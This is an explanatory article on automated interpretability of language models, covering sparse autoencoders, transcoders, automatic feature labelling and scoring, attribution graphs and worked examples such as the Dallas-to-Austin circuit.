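# Automated interpretability with circuits of features

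## Features, circuits and automatic labels

Automated interpretability uses computer programs, usually large language models, to describe in plain language what happens inside a neural network. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. A typical description is a short label for one small part of a model, such as "words for American football positions" for a part that becomes active on text of that kind. Large models have millions of such parts, too many for people to inspect by hand.

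Most automated labelling programs label each part of a model separately, using the texts on which it is active. Some newer methods start from circuits. A circuit is a set of interacting parts that produces a given behaviour, together with their influence on one another and on the model's output. A label based on a circuit can reflect both what activates a part and what the part then changes.

### Inside a language model

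A language model predicts how a text continues. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The paper treats it as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next, according to the model.

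Every layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two updates in a form equivalent to this, leaving out a normalisation step:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block has several heads, each of which calculates how much weight to give every earlier token and then copies a transformed part of those tokens' vectors into the current token's vector. In "The cat was hungry, so it", a head might carry information about "cat" to the position of "it". The MLP block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function. The outputs of this function are the activations of the block's neurons. The block then multiplies these activations by a second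 matrix and adds the result to the stream.

A neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights determine the direction in which it then pushes the residual stream. A description of a neuron can cover either when it activates or what effect it has, and the difference matters in much of automated interpretability. Because every block adds its output to the same stream, an analyst can split the final vector, and with it the logits, into contributions from individual parts of the model.

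### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads can be polysemantic too. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for some property of the input, such as being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks.

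For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions but has to represent three features. The three directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane, but they can be 120 degrees apart. Such triangles are among the arrangements found in the toy networks. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes this error. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, both of their readings drop to 0.5, and the function doesn't remove this error. The arrangement therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and two seldom occur together.

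The researchers who produced the toy results were unsure how far those results carry over to real language models. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. A network whose features are all perpendicular could still have polysemantic neurons if the features' directions do not line up with the neurons.

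Either way, the remedy is to look for the directions themselves, and the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, which they leave unchanged. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where σ sets most entries to zero. Training pushes x̂ to be close to x while keeping only a few entries of f active at a time. Each entry of f is then the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The dictionary is far wider than the vector it rewrites. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer for Google's Gemma 2 9B, of which between 30 and 66 are active on an average token, depending on the layer. From here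 on, "feature" mostly means a unit of this kind. Transcoders, a related design that imitates what an MLP layer computes, supply the features for most work on circuits.

SAE features are estimates, and a dictionary can yield good labels without recovering the network's own variables. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

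### How a program labels one feature

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into components, describe what the components do, and check the descriptions. SAEs do the first. Automatic labelling began as an attempt to do the other two for neurons. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024) describes the roles of three models: the subject model is the one under study, the explainer writes a label for a neuron, and the simulator predicts the neuron's activations from that label alone. OpenAI's team ran 50,000 texts through the subject model and, for each neuron, gave the explainer the 20 on which it was most active. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons got one that scored at least 0.8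 out of 1.

A year later, Paulo and colleagues built the version for SAE features that many later pipelines draw on. It first runs the subject model over a large sample of text (in their case, 10 million tokens in stretches of 256) and records where each feature is active. The results depend on the sample. About 15% of the features in the 131,000-feature dictionaries never fired on this one, compared with about 1% on text closer to the training data.

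The explainer then receives excerpts for one feature. Paulo and colleagues used 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with markers around the active tokens and the strength of each activation listed underneath. In one demonstration in their prompt, the markers surround phrases such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." With Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, labelling a million features would cost about $200.

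A feature's label depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer sees. For one feature, the strongest activations led to a label about buffers, as things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to a broader label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label was right, and with it a scoring model could tell active from inactive texts 93% of the time, compared with 74% for the narrower label. For another feature, the strongest excerpts worked better. They gave a clear label about food and leftovers (89%), while the wider sample gave a vague label about prepositions and articles that did little better than guessing (54%). Wider sampling gave better labels on average, but neither method was best for every feature.

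Current pipelines still use this design. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes excerpts from several bands of activation strength, plus some documents where the feature is inactive. It marks every token whose activation is above 10% of the feature's maximum and has Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write a label of at most 20 words. The same model then uses the label to predict which band each document came from. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual bands.

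### Scoring a label

Simulation scoring is the 2023 method of checking a label. A simulator reads the label and a text, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

An example from EleutherAI, the research group behind the 2024 pipeline, can serve to work through the arithmetic. A feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that the explainer misses the condition and writes "the word 'stop'". Take two invented texts, count each word as one token, and let the feature's true activation be 8 where it fires:

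| | I | don't | stop | here | The | bus | stop | moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The true activations average 1 and the predicted ones average 2. The products of the paired deviations from these averages sum to 48, and the squared deviations sum to 56 and 96. The correlation is therefore 48 / √(56 × 96), or about 0.65. On the first text alone it would be 1. The penalty for the faulty label comes entirely from the bus stop, and a test that consists mostly of texts that activate the feature will contain few such cases. For this reason, EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall (the share of a feature's real activations that the label predicts) at the expense of precision (the share of predicted activations that are real).

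Paulo and colleagues introduced detection scoring, which simplifies the task and adds inactive texts. A scoring model receives the label and a handful of whole texts, and outputs 1 or 0 for each according to whether the feature should be active anywhere in it. The score is the share of correct answers. Suppose there are ten texts: two contain "don't stop", two contain "won't stop", two contain "stop" in some other setting, and four do not contain the word. The feature is active on the first four. With the label "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, the scoring model picks six texts and gets eight of the ten right, for an accuracy of 0.8, with a recall of 4/4 and a precision of 4/6. With the label "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow, it picks two texts and has the same accuracy, but with a recall of 2/4 and a precision of 2/2.

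The two bus-stop texts were chosen deliberately for that example. Random inactive texts would seldom contain the word, so the broad label would look nearly perfect. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest drawing counterexamples from features with similar directions. Their companion method, fuzzing, works at the level of tokens. Some excerpts have markers around the wrong words, and the scoring model has to identify the excerpts with the right words marked. Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it described the kind of word that activates the feature but gave almost no idea of the kind of text in which this happens.

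Detection is now largely preferred to simulation for practical reasons. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $590 by detection, against $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation. The two methods agree with human ratings about equally well, at 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation (fuzzing reached 0.69). Simulation scores can also be unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports a feature of a small model, Pythia-160M, for which the explainer wrote nearly the same label about algebraic equations from five different draws of text. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The example was hand-picked, but it is enough reason not to rely heavily on a single simulation score.

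A single score also doesn't show what kind of fault a label has. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures instead, each of which relies on a language model to evaluate the label.

Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough for a model to write texts that activate the feature. The evaluating model writes new texts that express the labelled concept, and the metric compares the feature's activation on these with its activation on ordinary texts from a large corpus. If P is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly than the ordinary one, clarity is |2P − 1|. It is 0 when P is 0.5 and 0.8 when P is 0.9.

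Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural text. The evaluating model rates whether excerpts from different levels of activation express the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The measure excludes the partial cases and compares the feature's activations on the other two sets. It is high when texts with the concept tend to activate the feature more than texts without it.

Purity uses the same rated excerpts to measure whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It is the average precision when the excerpts are ranked from strongest to weakest activation. If only the first and third excerpts have the concept, the precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the purity is their average, 0.83. A polysemantic feature has lower purity if its label covers only one of its meanings.

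Faithfulness measures how much steering a feature increases the presence of its concept in the subject model's output. Researchers multiply the feature's activation by various factors while the subject model continues random texts, then use the evaluating model to find the share of continuations that contain the concept. If R₀ is the share when the feature is set to zero and R_max is the highest share under any factor, faithfulness is (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if steering brings no increase. For example, a rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2.

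Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", labelled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high, since the texts that activate it mention belts. Its clarity is low, because a model asked to write about belts will write about trousers rather than use the expression. The measures have two other limitations. They treat a concept as either present in a text or absent, and faithfulness counts only increases, so suppressing a concept does not raise a feature's score.

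### Adding what a feature does to the output

Three of the four FADE measures, like the standard pipeline as a whole, concern the input side. OpenAI's team pointed out this limitation in 2023. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or keep count of sentences, and the activating texts would look the same in both cases. In the same year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found little causal effect behind even the most confident GPT-4 labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Paulo and colleagues later described "output features", which are easier to explain by their effects than by their inputs. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple theme.

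Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, turned this into two labelling methods that need no activating texts. The first, VocabProj, applies the model's unembedding matrix directly to the feature's direction v:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

The vector w has one entry per token in the vocabulary, and the explainer writes a label from the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest entries. Computing w takes a single matrix multiplication, but it captures only the feature's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through later layers. The second method, TokenChange, includes both. It runs the model on 32 short random prompts, once normally and once with the feature's activation held at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

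The leading example is a feature that is active on sentences about business and financial competition. A label based only on those sentences would miss the feature's effect on the output, where it promotes words related to war. Together, the sentences and the promoted words point to "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war", which neither would suggest alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against both the inputs and the outputs of a feature. In the input test, which is similar to the clarity measure, a language model writes sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not, and the label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge model gets three sets of texts, one from steering the feature and two from steering random other features, and must pick the set that matches the label. Random guessing would succeed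 a third of the time. Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test and output-centric labels generally did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually did better on both tests than any single method. In a manual check of 100 features where both labels had passed, the input and output labels were similar in 41 cases. They described complementary aspects of the feature in 23 cases, the output label was a more general version of the input label in another 23, and the two had no clear relation in 13.

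The output methods can also describe "dead" features, which activating texts cannot describe because no text in the sample activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output labels and tokens to construct prompts for 1,850 of these features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. They tried around 1,600 prompts per feature, so a success is better evidence that the feature was not dead than that its label was right. The output methods are also limited because they describe every feature in terms of vocabulary tokens, which suits a feature for war better than one that tracks position in a sentence.

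Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, uses a simpler version of the idea. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes an explainer that receives a list of the tokens a feature promotes most and a separate list of the tokens that come immediately after its strongest activations. The older method described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The new method labeled it "cities", because the promoted tokens were all cities. If the tokens that follow an activation share a pattern, the label takes the form "say X". For example, a feature once labeled "citation numbers" is now labeled "say 8", because the next token in every excerpt was 8.

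The "say 8" label in the second example deserves some caution because it is based on the text that followed in the corpus, which is a correlation and not a measured effect on the model. Lin notes that the tokens the feature promotes directly have nothing to do with the number 8. The feature may well raise the probability of an 8 through later layers, but only a TokenChange-style experiment would show this. Lin also expects the method to do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, since the explainer often works from lists of tokens without their context. Neuronpedia's attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a particular prompt, use labels of this kind by default for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B.

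### Two senses of circuit-level interpretation

A feature's promoted tokens show its effect on the model's output, but not which earlier features activated it or which later features pass its effect along. Methods that use information about these connections do one of two different jobs, though both are called circuit-level or circuit-based interpretation.

In the first, the label still describes one feature, and the circuit provides extra evidence about it. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to a feature's activation through attention, and shows the explainer those tokens instead of the whole excerpt. In the "stop" example, the feature is active only on "stop", so a record of activations leaves "don't" or "won't" unmarked, but such a trace could reveal them. The result is an ordinary feature label,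 so FADE and detection scoring apply unchanged, and it can be compared directly with an activation-based label.

The second job is to label a group of features, or to explain a circuit as a whole. In 2023, OpenAI said its long-term aim was to automatically find and explain entire circuits, with neurons and attention heads working together. When a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, several features related to Texas may be active at once, and an analyst can treat them as one step, "Texas", between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". The label then describes the group's role in a computation, which detection scoring cannot confirm, because features can be active on texts about Texas without contributing to the answer. Shi and colleagues note that a feature that can be described well in words is not necessarily one that the network uses. The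 natural test is to change the whole group during a run and see whether the answer changes as the label implies.

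## How transcoders turn a model's computation into a graph of features

To place a feature in a circuit, researchers need to know how much earlier features contributed to its activation and how much it contributed to later ones. Attention blocks are fairly easy to trace for a given prompt because, once the attention weights are known, the heads only apply fixed matrices to vectors and add the results. MLP blocks are harder to trace, so researchers usually use transcoders for them.

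### Why SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP block

Suppose one SAE describes the vector that enters an MLP block and another describes the vector that comes out. A feature of the first SAE is a direction that affects many of the block's neurons. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, and an output feature depends on their combined output, so the path between two features can run through thousands of neurons.

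An analyst can still estimate the connection on one text, usually by multiplying the first feature's activation, z, by the gradient ∂z′/∂z, the rate at which the second feature's activation, z′, changes with z. That gradient depends on the state of all the neurons in between, and therefore on the rest of the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later feature. A measurement on one text doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would fail to activate it in other texts. Averaging over many texts gives a more general answer but doesn't show how important the connection is in any one of them.

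### Transcoders

A transcoder takes the same input x as the MLP block and tries to produce the same output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The equations have the same form as those of an SAE, and the difference lies in the training objective:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the block's output and the transcoder's approximation of it. In an SAE, this term would instead be the distance between x and the SAE's reconstruction of x. The second term is the sum of the feature activations, so it favours solutions with few active features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

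Each feature has an encoder vector e, its row of W_enc, and a decoder vector d, its column of W_dec. These correspond to a neuron's input and output weights. The only nonlinear step is inside each feature, and no neurons remain between one feature's output and the next feature's input.

This design would be of little use for automated interpretability if its features were harder to label. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 and 38 of them respectively. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, ran a larger comparison with EleutherAI's 2024 labelling pipeline. Most of their transcoders were "skip" transcoders, which add a linear term W_skip x to the output, so that the sparse features don't have to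 imitate the simple linear part of the block's behaviour. These are the average scores for dictionaries with 32 active features per token:

| Model | Fuzzing: SAE / skip transcoder | Detection: SAE / skip transcoder | Simulation: SAE / skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% / 86.4% | 70.2% / 80.9% | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% / 89.5% | 72.7% / 83.8% | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% / 85.7% | 71.7% / 79.4% | 0.34 / 0.44 |
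| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% / 84.6% | 75.8% / 79.6% | 0.35 / 0.44 |

The skip term accounts for little of the transcoders' advantage in labelling. A plain transcoder for Pythia-160M scored 85.4% on fuzzing and 78.7% on detection, close to the skip version. The skip term did help the transcoder imitate the model. Inserting the plain transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the SAE and 0.73% for the skip transcoder. The comparison covered only SAEs trained on MLP outputs, while many SAEs in use describe the residual stream, and it used only activation-based labels.

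### Cross-layer transcoders

If every layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often turns up in layer after layer, because the model keeps strengthening information that it will need later. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature do the work of the whole series. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used CLTs for the models they studied at the AI company Anthropic. A CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, ℓ, but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

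a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The vector a_ℓ holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output, y_ℓ. Training covers all layers together and minimises the sum of the squared errors ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, λ Σ tanh(c‖W_dec,i‖a_i), where the sum runs over the features i. Because tanh levels off at 1, making an already strong feature stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty.

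For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues used one transcoder per layer and found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them with features in layer 1, and the average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can leave out parts of the model's computation. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other through several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange, which may well take place in the original model.

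CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, since each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it contributes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. Their own largest CLT had 30 million features and imitated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. About 235 of its features were active on an average token, and by their measure of error, it left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained.

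### The weight of an edge

An attribution graph describes how a model computed its next token on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each token, the most likely output tokens, and "error nodes", which represent what the transcoder failed to imitate. An edge from node s to node t shows how much s contributed to t.

The formula for an edge follows from the structure of the residual stream. The input to feature t is the dot product of its encoder vector e_t with the stream at its layer and token. The stream is a running total, and one of its terms is a_s d_s, the activation of feature s times its decoder vector. If that vector arrived unchanged, its contribution to t would be:

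a_s (d_s · e_t)

Two things can change it on the way: attention heads and the normalisation steps, which rescale the stream. Neither is linear in general, because the scaling factors and the attention weights themselves depend on the stream. Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the model once on the prompt, record these quantities and hold them constant. Everything between d_s and e_t then amounts to multiplication by a matrix J (the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each entry of one vector changes with each entry of another). The edge weight is:

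A(s→t) = a_s · d_sᵀ J e_t

For a CLT, the formula sums such terms over every layer between s and t to which s contributes. For an edge that leads to an output token, the token's row of the unembedding matrix replaces e_t. Calculating J also holds the MLP outputs constant, so an edge measures only the direct effect of s on t. An effect that passes through a third feature appears in the graph as two edges. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before JumpReLU. A single backward pass through the model, the operation that computes gradients in training, gives all of these edges.

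The formula also separates what depends on the prompt from what doesn't. The activation a_s varies with the text, while the product d_s · e_t is fixed by the weights once training is over. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders mainly to get this separation, since the fixed products show what could activate a feature on any text, although some large products connect features that are never active together. The separation is less clean for a path through an attention head, because the head's transformation of the vector is fixed but its attention weight depends on the prompt. The graph holds that weight constant, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to them.

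### An example with three features

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation. The prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the numbers are invented.

A "Texas" feature is active on the token "Dallas" with strength 4, and its decoder vector is (1, 0). An attention head then copies the stream from "Dallas" to the last token with a weight of 0.5 and no other change. After that, a "say a capital" feature is active on the last token with strength 3, and its decoder vector is (0, 1). In a later layer, a "say Austin" feature has an encoder vector of (2, 1), a threshold of 5 and a decoder vector of (2, 0). The unembedding vector for "Austin" is (0.5, 1).

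| Edge | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Texas → say Austin | 4 × 0.5 × (1×2 + 0×1) | 4 |
| say a capital → say Austin | 3 × (0×2 + 1×1) | 3 |
| say Austin → "Austin" logit | 7 × (2×0.5 + 0×1) | 7 |
| Texas → "Austin" logit | 4 × 0.5 × (1×0.5 + 0×1) | 1 |
| say a capital → "Austin" logit | 3 × (0×0.5 + 1×1) | 3 |

The input to "say Austin" is 4 + 3 = 7. This is above the threshold, so the feature's activation is 7, the value used in the third row. Together, the three features add 7 + 1 + 3 = 11 to the logit.

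The edges are exact for this run of the model, but they don't always predict what happens if someone changes a feature. Removing "Texas" would lower the logit by 8, but the edges predict a drop of only 5 (1 directly and 4 through "say Austin"). The actual drop is larger because the input to "say Austin" would fall to 3, below its threshold, and the feature would switch off.

### Replacement models and error nodes

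A graph of transcoder features describes the original model only as well as the transcoders imitate it. The strictest test is to replace every MLP block with its imitation and run the resulting "replacement model" without correcting its errors. Small errors in early layers then distort the inputs to later ones. With a 10-million-feature CLT for an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

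A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still gives that figure, about 50%, as the rate for complete replacement by a CLT. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for the small model Qwen3-0.6B agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, but the prompts came from the few kinds of task in that study, so the result can't be compared with Anthropic's test on varied text. Imitating each block more accurately doesn't guarantee a better replacement. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a small selection of a model's own neurons, after light training, imitated the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but kept the model's predictions closer to the original.

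Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs from a "local" replacement model for each prompt, which adds the transcoder's error at every layer and token back in as a constant. With attention and normalisation also held constant, the local model's activations and output match the original's exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it would hold even for a very poor transcoder, whose errors would then supply most of the computation. Each error appears in the graph as an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming edges and no label, so a path traced backwards stops there.

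A better test of the local model is to disturb it and the original model in the same way and compare the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). The changes in the two models differ more with each layer after that. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones on the original model.

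### Pruning a graph and scoring it

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce it by ranking the nodes according to their influence on the output, through all possible paths. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide the edges into each node by their total so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, each entry is the share of one node's input that comes from another. The entries of A² give the shares that arrive in two steps, those of A³ in three, and so on. The total influence is therefore:

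B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the toy example, the logit gets 7/11 of its input from "say Austin", 3/11 from "say a capital" and 1/11 from "Texas". "Say Austin" gets 4/7 of its own input from "Texas" and 3/7 from "say a capital". The influence of "Texas" on the logit is its direct share plus its share through "say Austin", which is 1/11 + (7/11 × 4/7) = 5/11. By the same method, "say a capital" has an influence of 6/11.

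The pruning program keeps nodes, starting with the most influential, until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. It then does the same for edges, with a default of 98%. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27. The same threshold can give graphs of very different sizes with other models and transcoders. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and had about 585 features left at 70%. They had to lower the threshold to 40% to get graphs of 40 to 80 features.

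Ranking by influence has some experimental support. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time, by setting them to zero, for every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from prompt tokens rather than errors. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming edges that comes from tokens or features, with more weight on influential nodes.

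To calculate the two scores for the toy example, suppose "Texas" gets 3 of its 4 units of input from the token "Dallas" and 1 from an error node, and "say a capital" gets 2 of its 3 units from the token "capital" and 1 from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from tokens, which is (5/11 × 3/4) + (6/11 × 2/3), or 0.70. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. That share is 1 for the output, 1 for "say Austin", 3/4 for "Texas" and 2/3 for "say a capital". Their weights are 1, 7/11, 5/11 and 6/11, so the average is 0.89.

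Replacement scores are lower than completeness scores because errors accumulate along a path. If every node got a fifth of its input from errors, a path of two steps would keep 0.8² = 64% of its influence and a path of four steps 41%. This helps explain the advantage of CLTs. On one of Anthropic's example prompts, the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, while the completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

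Newer CLTs have reached higher scores on small open models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Anthropic used different models and prompts, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from better transcoders. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review with contributors from several laboratories, describe a more direct comparison on GPT-2. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders even with the same number of parameters, but the gap was not dramatic. Skip transcoders imitated each block more accurately than plain ones but generally had lower replacement scores. Training one set of transcoders to match the model's final predictions improved that match but lowered the replacement score slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A good result on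 one of these measures is therefore only weak evidence of good results on the others.

### Open tools

Anthropic's transcoders are not public, but open software now covers every step. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph from a single prompt, prunes it, displays it and lets the user change features to test an interpretation. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, given a set of transcoders for the model. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability.

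Neuronpedia offers the same functions on its website for people who don't write code, and in 2026 it added a tool whose graphs also trace attention. CLT-Forge, the library by Draye and colleagues, handles CLT training, labelling and display. Its developers trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

### How people read the Dallas graph

Someone still has to work out what the graph of features produced by the software means. In the standard example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

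The researchers began by examining each feature in the pruned graph. They could look at the texts that activate it, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its strongest connections. Features near the start of a model are usually the easiest to label because many respond to a particular word. Many features near the end are also easy to label because they promote a particular word. Features in between tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

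They then grouped features with the same role into supernodes, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The right grouping depends on the prompt. One of the Texas features is active on texts about the state's law and government, which might matter a great deal on another prompt, but here only its connection to Texas matters. In a different graph, for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts, because only the initial D was relevant.

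Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. The second condition can exclude features that activate on similar texts. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph activates just before the word "Austin" but makes the model less likely to produce it. Someone labeling it by its activations could easily call it a "say Austin" feature. The researchers also tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

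In the grouped graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin" and then to the answer. "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route through "Texas" and the memorised shortcut.

To test this reading, Lindsey and colleagues steered one supernode at a time in the original model. They had fixed the labels and groups before seeing any results. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. For a more specific test, they ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and collected the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features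 and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the strongest of these results because it predicts a particular new answer. Some of the others are less informative because the steering method holds MLP outputs constant up to a chosen layer, so changing one feature will almost certainly affect a feature it has a direct edge to. Effects on later features and on the answer are better evidence. The researchers also set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero is often not enough to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strong interventions are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

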